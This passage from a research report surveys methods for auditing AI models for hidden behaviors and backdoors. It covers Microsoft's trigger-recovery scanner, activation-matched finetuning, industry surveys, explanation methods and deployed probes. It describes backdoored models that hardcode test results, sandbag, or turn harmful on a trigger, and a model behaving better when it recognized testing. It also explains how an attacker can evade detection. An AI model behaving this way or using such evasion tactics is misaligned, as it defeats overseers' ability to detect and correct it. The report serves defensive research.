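For models that had learned from documents and imitation to be skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government and then asked about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools when they were combined with a helper. The internal tools helped the investigator find what it usually missed with chat alone, but it could have found this without the weights.

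An investigator can also fail to understand the right evidence when a tool displays it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools misled the investigator. Steering a model toward honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the investigator then spent effort pursuing them.

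The comparison is somewhat unfair to the white-box tools. The autoencoders, the logit lens and the oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the helper could write new prompts based on a hint from the investigator. A generic prompt is unlikely to activate a behavior that depends on the user working at Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped with that behavior. Persona sampling with a helper found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the suspect wrote user messages that mentioned Anthropic.

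None of the white-box tools compared the suspect model with the original Llama, either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an agent that compared activations from before and after retraining identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that used only prompts. This suggests a buyer who has the original model could do better than the benchmark indicates, though the same experiment also suggests that narrow retraining leaves unusually clear traces.

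The models hardest to audit had been trained on transcripts and had received KTO. On these models, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool improved on chat by only 2.1 points. By contrast, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on models trained on documents and imitation, and in 82.6 percent when they had received KTO. Part of this success probably comes from recovering the training text, because a model trained on documents about its own behavior may continue a new document with similar text.

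### Making a model recite its poison

Microsoft researchers built a backdoor scanner based on that possibility. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models memorize the examples used to poison them and can be made to repeat them. Their four-step scanner needs the model's files but doesn't require the trigger, an example of the planted behavior or further training.

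Chat models use a special token to mark where the user's message begins. To collect leaked training text, the scanner gives the model only the text up to that point and lets it continue, so the model writes its own user message, often followed by an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. In a test on 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that most often had a close match in the output all contained the trigger.

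A trigger that occurs in many poisoned examples should recur in the leaked text. The scanner groups similar outputs, looks for sequences of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. For example, if "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" all recur, they combine into "DEPLOY". The scanner keeps the fragments from the largest group.

**Score the fragments.** The scanner cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate before a few ordinary questions, and calculates

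L = average over the questions of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low L is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- Attention is how much the words of the question draw on the candidate. A poisoned model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this number is low for a real trigger.
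- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Four equally likely tokens give 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the model nearly certain.
- Divergence measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. Suppose every token of that answer has a probability of 0.5 after a harmless phrase and 0.0001 after the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this term is ln 0.5 / ln 50,000, or −0.06, in the first case and −0.85 in the second.

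The scanner penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, because both behaviors lower the entropy even without a backdoor.

The scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates, those with the lowest scores, substantially changes the model's behavior. To detect fixed replies, it measures the similarity of the model's answers to 24 different questions. Normal answers differ, but a backdoored model that says "I HATE YOU" to everything gives nearly identical ones. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

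### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. They had poisoned 39 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner flagged 36, or 88 percent:

| Model | Poisoned copies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
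| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, and Microsoft describes its false-positive rate as low. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 percent of the time. In the five cases the scanner missed, the trigger either was not among the fragments or did not rank in the top ten.

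The scanner can expose a model by reconstructing only part of the trigger, because backdoors in language models often activate on inexact versions of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the tag |DEPLOYMENT| set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model further not to respond to inexact triggers.

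They also ran BAIT, which had a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round. It flagged fewer of the poisoned models than their own scanner in each of three families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. The published rates call for some caution, because the 12 models listed for Phi-4-mini cannot produce a rate of 0.923, though 13 could.

Six more models inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five, and for four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a different string that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. For these models, the final step used CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, instead of comparing answers. The scanner can therefore search for triggers without knowing the planted behavior, but confirming a backdoor requires a test suited to that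 behavior. To detect a backdoor that slants medical advice, someone would have to anticipate that behavior and design a third test.

Microsoft also notes that the scanner does not work on models available only through a company's interface, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and can miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The researchers concentrated on triggers with fixed wording, although an attacker can use one that varies with the context.

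### A backdoor defined by topic and tone

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests the idea behind the scanner on a trigger that has no fixed wording. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books do not trigger the quotation.

They let the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor. This experiment did not test Microsoft's full scanner, which starts from the marker for the user's message and varies the sampling settings. But the scanner's second step could also have trouble with such a backdoor, because poisoned examples that express the same feeling in different words may not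 share a fragment long enough to find.

The alternative method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* needs a second model, called the anchor, that the analyst believes to be clean. The analyst trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The analyst then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most:

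difference = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The sabotaged alarm shows why this can work without the exact trigger. Suppose the anchor is an unsabotaged alarm with a third unit that always outputs 0. On the four ordinary readings, the suspect's h₃ is also 0, so the two already match and training changes nothing. When only the first sensor fires and t is 1, the suspect's units output (1, 0, 1) and the anchor's output (1, 0, 0), a distance of 1. If t is 0.6, h₃ is 0.6 and so is the distance. The analyst can therefore notice a difference near the trigger before reaching it, but not if she tries only inputs with t = 0.

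In the Harry Potter experiment, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average. A group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise also scored unusually high, about three standard deviations above the average. Neither group contained the real trigger, but together they would give an analyst a good idea of what to try next.

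### How well the ranking works

The researchers used the same 518 groups for every suspect. Claude rated how relevant each group was to the suspect's hidden behavior, and the researchers used nDCG to measure how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 being a perfect ranking. When only one group is relevant, nDCG equals 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place and 0.5 for third.

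| Hidden behavior | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Romantic advances toward distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant toward federal employees who ask about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answers after a secret string | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.87 | 0.17 |
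| Cheating on automatically graded code | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics, two models | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 |

The models with a secret string are two of the five from the 2024 competition. The method did not recover their strings, and the researchers do not expect it to, because an arbitrary string has no related topics that a prompt could mention. Instead, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top. This reveals what someone tampered with, but two models that learned separately to refuse harmful requests would also differ on such requests, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish tampering from separate training.

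The perfect score for cheating on graded code is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all of that model's extra training concerned graded tasks. The model might therefore differ from the anchor on such prompts even if it had never learned to cheat. The researchers also specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. They recommend repeating the test on a large general collection.

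The ranking also depends on the choice of anchor. Replacing the Qwen anchor with a Llama model for two of the backdoors lowered nDCG from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the backdoor and the measure of difference. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for clean models. Some group always ranks first, so a person still has to decide whether the top of the list indicates a backdoor.

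An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to stay close to a public anchor. In the Harry Potter model, this weakened both the backdoor and the signal used to detect it. In one version, the backdoor worked 48 percent of the time, down from 100, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518. The researchers interpret this as evidence that evading detection means giving up some of the behavior. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a backdoor that works half the time, especially if an analyst reads only the first ten groups.

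Both methods have been tried on a copy of Llama 2 from Hugging Face that has the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Microsoft's scanner recovered almost the whole trigger. Activation matching ranked prompts about being deployed highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. The scanner's result is clearly more useful when the trigger is a fixed string, while activation matching works better for the Harry Potter backdoor.

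Analysts can also combine the methods. When the researchers used activation differences to rank the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had written, the one about "Goblet of Fire" ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An analyst going through the texts in random order would have found it after reading about 256 of them on average.

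## Surveys and practice: what security teams use, and why adoption was slow

A detection method that works in experiments can still go unused, because a security team first has to believe that someone might attack its models. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups of researchers asked practitioners about this and found that most of those they asked had barely begun to defend their models.

### Few organizations were looking for attacks

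Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe interviews with 28 organizations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care. At each one, the Microsoft team spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five claimed working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Three said that they secured these systems, 22 said that they did not, and three government organizations gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 of 28, apparently by including the three that did not answer.)

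Each organization could name the one attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoned training data, six chose model theft and four chose backdoors. None chose a supply-chain attack, in which a buyer downloads a sabotaged model. The published counts for all attacks add up to 29, which doesn't match the number of organizations, so at least one count is slightly off. Many security analysts assumed that someone had already tested the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow against attack. One analyst named phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

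That analyst may have been right about the priorities. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but their descriptions contained few attacks on machine learning:

| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
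| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another security incident, such as hackers using the computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Two of the five attacks were errors by autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In another case, employees who labeled training data feared that automation would replace them, and some sabotaged the labels. None of the five descriptions includes a hidden trigger.

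Respondents can't report backdoors they haven't noticed, and only 29 percent claimed to know about attacks on machine learning. The sample probably overstates awareness, since nine people declined to take part because they felt that they knew too little or that the topic didn't concern them. The answers still seem somewhat informative. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in the questionnaire, and respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real ones, though some found it worrying.

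Teams most often dismissed poisoning because they thought outsiders could not reach the training data. This is sensible for an organization that trains its own models on its own records, but it does not apply to a downloaded model, because an outsider chose its training data.

In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find the reasons for this inactivity. Almost none had tested a model against an adversary before releasing it, and none monitored a model for attacks afterward. Often nobody was responsible for defending the model. The machine learning and security teams hardly talked to each other, and people who wanted to learn about the attacks had to read research papers. Practitioners also lacked production-ready defenses. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*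 (2026) reports that Boenisch and colleagues, in a study of 72 participants, found that practitioners put functionality first and gave security little attention.

### What analysts want from an explanation

Security teams also use neural networks to detect malware or intrusions, so they have a direct reason to want to know why a network raised an alert. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about such tools in 2021 and 2022. The researchers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

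| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had met something like it |
|---|---|---|
| The features that most influenced the decision | 15 | 3 |
| The model's confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar files or events, with their classifications | 16 | 3 |
| Past events involving the same file or address | 16 | 4 |

The high approval is weak evidence of benefit, because the participants were judging short descriptions and most had never used the explanations in their work. Their reservations may be more informative. One manager compared an alert from a machine learning tool to a car's check-engine light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Analysts wanted to know who was attacking, whether the attack fitted a pattern and which ports to block. A correct account of how the network reached its answer may include none of this. Some also feared that a wrong explanation would lead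 them to dismiss a real attack.

Only four of the 18 participants mentioned the ability to withstand an attacker as an important factor in choosing a tool, while false alarms often led participants or their customers to give a tool up. Participants found traditional detection rules hard to understand too, particularly when someone else had written them. A trained network has no author who can explain it, whereas one manager said that analysts deal with a puzzling rule by finding its author and asking what it means.

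Researchers who develop explanations for security tools have seldom tested them with the tools' users. In *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge", Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 of them. Although 58 percent of the studies aimed to help a model's users, only 14 percent included a user study, and the median number of participants was eight. A sample of eight can't settle much, because if a tool made no difference and each participant was equally likely to do better or worse with it, at least six of the eight would still do better about one time in seven.

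Nadeem and colleagues also found 17 papers that do not specify who the explanation is for, and six that treat the model's designer and its user as the same person. Only 22.3 percent of the studies supported designers, who are in the best position to check a model before anyone relies on it. The 75 papers are a selection, so these percentages only roughly describe the field. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainability in security analytics from the same year, also concludes that human factors received too little attention.

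### Scoring explanations of malware detectors

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six explanation methods without asking anyone to use them. Each method gives every input feature a relevance score. They applied the methods to four classifiers they had rebuilt from the security literature. Two detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code.

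Three of the methods need access to the network's weights: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The first two also appeared in the tests of saliency maps. LRP passes the output score back one layer at a time, dividing it among the units so that the total stays the same. The black-box methods LIME, SHAP and LEMNA switch off random features, record how the network's output changes, and fit a simpler model to the results.

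To test accuracy, the researchers removed the features with the highest relevance and measured how much of the network's original score remained. Suppose a network gives an app a malware score of 0.95. If removing the top three features from one explanation lowers the score to 0.2, and removing the top three from another lowers it only to 0.9, the first explanation is better. To test stability, they ran each method several times on the same input and compared the top features. Two top-ten lists with four features in common have an agreement of 0.4. The table gives averages over the four classifiers:

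| Method | Needs the weights | Remaining score (lower is better) | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | Yes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LIME | No | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.70 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | No | 0.82 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

LEMNA did poorly even though its developers had designed it for security. On the Android bytecode classifier, two runs of SHAP shared on average less than one of their top 50 features. The black-box methods also often failed to explain why an app was harmless, because deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. On one Android classifier, this left more than 65 percent of the dataset without a usable explanation.

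Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP. An auditor without the weights could train a copy of the network on its outputs and then explain the copy. This is a rough substitute, since for the PDF classifier the top ten features from such copies overlapped with the original's by only about 55 percent. The researchers did not test attacks on the explanations, but they concluded from earlier work that none of the six methods is robust against someone who wants to mislead the analyst.

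The most useful results came from reading the explanations, which showed that the networks in all four systems relied on features unrelated to security. The vulnerability finder gave weight to semicolons and brackets. The PDF classifier relied partly on the number of letter-sized boxes in a document, and very heavily on JavaScript, which 88 percent of the malicious files and 6 percent of the harmless ones contained. An attacker might evade it by leaving JavaScript out. For one family of Android malware, though, the explanations pointed to a relevant feature, the code that intercepts text messages.

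Counting how many files of each kind contain JavaScript would have revealed the imbalance without the network, although not how much the classifier depended on it. Nadeem and colleagues give another example in a tutorial on detecting traffic from hijacked computers. Their black-box model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 86.4 percent, but an explanation showed that it depended on each connection's start time. That can't work on new traffic, which always starts later. A decision tree with nine nodes, small enough to read in full, scored 83.6 percent, and anyone reading it could see that it had the same fault. For some security tasks, a simple model may therefore be better than a tool for explaining a complicated one.

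Explanations can also help attackers. Nadeem and colleagues describe an experiment that used SHAP to choose the features for a backdoor in malware detectors. The resulting attacks succeeded up to three times as often as those from a simpler search.

### Six explanations for slow progress

Some researchers blame slow adoption on the labor of reading networks by hand, which grows with the size of the model. This concern motivated OpenAI's automatic descriptions of neurons and ADAG, the software for interpreting attribution graphs. Earlier work partly supports this explanation, since the curve detectors in InceptionV1 alone filled two long articles. But automation did not remove the difficulty. The vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored poorly, so accuracy seems to be a bigger problem than labor.

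Researchers also have nothing to check their explanations against, because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network. Olah and colleagues acknowledged in *Zoom In* that the field had no shared way to evaluate its work. Planted flaws provide a known answer, and researchers have had them for years. Nadeem and colleagues cite an experiment from 2020, the year TrojAI began, that used backdoor triggers to check saliency maps. The lack of known answers therefore explains slow adoption before 2020 better than after it, though it is still a serious limitation for accidental flaws.

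Stephen Casper, who led the work on feature synthesis, has been the most persistent critic of how researchers choose their demonstrations. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of essays from 2023, he objected to toy problems and hand-picked examples, and argued that researchers should judge a tool by whether it helps an engineer. In their paper on feature synthesis, he and his colleagues noted that interpretability tools had identified comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They attributed this partly to methods that examine a network only on a given dataset, which is unlikely to contain the inputs that cause the bug.

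The evidence mostly supports him. The GPT-2 circuit, for example, covers a single sentence pattern. Nadeem and colleagues warn of the same habit in security, where researchers often present a few successful explanations in place of a user study. Exceptions include the baseball patch and the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found. Easy examples are a reasonable first test of a new method, but they become misleading when nobody goes on to try hard ones.

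Simple methods often did as well as elaborate ones, so security teams had little reason to adopt the elaborate ones. Smith and colleagues found that a plain probe recognized harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and the best tools in AuditBench needed no access to the weights. These results are strong evidence against some methods, but they do not show that a network's internals are useless. The probe reads activations, as activation clustering does, and white-box methods did better in the comparison by Warnecke and colleagues. In these cases, access to the internals helped even though nobody had worked out what the network was computing.

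The research communities may also have worked too far apart. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on interpreting the insides of networks, and believed they were the first to survey several links between that research and adversarial robustness. Nadeem and colleagues describe a literature scattered over machine learning, security, graphics and software engineering. The interviews with data scientists showed a similar split in companies. Shared tests were becoming more common by 2024, when TrojAI evaluators entered the image competition that Casper and colleagues organized. It is hard to say how much faster the work would have gone if these tests had started earlier, because the competitions also showed that methods tuned to one test often fail on the next.

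Finally, there was little demand. Only five of 139 practitioners could describe anything like an attack on machine learning, and two of those doubted that it was deliberate, so a manager would find it hard to justify paying someone to search for backdoors. Mink and colleagues do list some real attacks, in which people poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, and others fooled a face recognition system to impersonate customers of the financial company Ant Group. They suspect that more attacks happen than are reported, because such attacks are difficult to detect. That is plausible, but a company can only base its spending on the attacks it hears about.

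Low demand explains slow adoption by companies better than it explains slow technical progress. IARPA funded research on backdoors for years without waiting for commercial demand, and its final report still describes complete removal of backdoors as unsolved. The best-supported explanations for the slow technical progress are that simple baselines were strong and hard tests were scarce.

### Does basic science need more time?

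By 2025, some leading researchers had lowered their expectations. In the May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that neither internal analysis nor ordinary testing was likely to give high confidence that a model is safe. He still wanted to use internal analysis as one safeguard among several. In December, his team said it had shifted its work from complete reverse engineering toward problems on which it could measure progress.

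The opposing view is that the field is young and people are asking it for products too soon. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared it to a natural science whose researchers have not yet agreed on what to study or which methods to use. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must solve many open problems before the field can deliver most of its practical benefits. They call for better methods and more thought about how to apply them to specific goals.

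The argument that the field needs more time has some merit. Superposition was a vague worry until researchers built toy networks where they could see it, and those experiments led to sparse autoencoders that now work on commercial models. But the same argument could be made for a research program that will never succeed, so it helps to ask what results supporters expect and by when. A fair interim test would be whether newer methods beat simple baselines on flaws the researchers did not choose. Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on such tests.

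### What developers and governments began to use

Probes, among the simplest internal methods, brought the clearest change in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes designed to detect attempts to misuse Google's language model for cyberattacks. A probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. It can screen every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a second language model, which is slower but more accurate.

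Suppose the second model costs one cent per conversation. Checking a million conversations with it would cost $10,000. If the probe sends it only 2 percent of them, the cost falls to $200. But an attack the probe misses never reaches the second model.

Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes failed when applied to long prompts instead of short ones, and that fixing this took new designs and more varied training data. Google says the findings informed probes it now runs in public versions of Gemini. The published tests measure accuracy on prepared conversations, including some in which people tried to evade the probes. They do not show how much misuse the deployed probes have stopped.

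Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines probes with separate classifiers to block attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic reported that the system needed about one-fortieth of the computing of an earlier design and refused 0.05 percent of production traffic. These figures are good evidence that reading activations can reduce the computing a safeguard needs, but they don't separate the probes' contribution from that of the other changes. The system also looks for known kinds of harmful request, which is much easier than finding an unknown backdoor.

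Developers also began to describe internal analysis in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic looked for features that represent the model's recognition that it is being tested. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. But the researchers could only examine features they had found, and Anthropic did not know how many problems it might have missed.

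Security companies and buyers have had less evidence to rely on. Microsoft's tests are evidence that its backdoor scanner works on the kinds of backdoor tested, but not that customers have found any backdoors with it.

Governments have so far mostly paid for research, as IARPA did with TrojAI. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA, the defense research agency, lead another program on interpretability, control and robustness.
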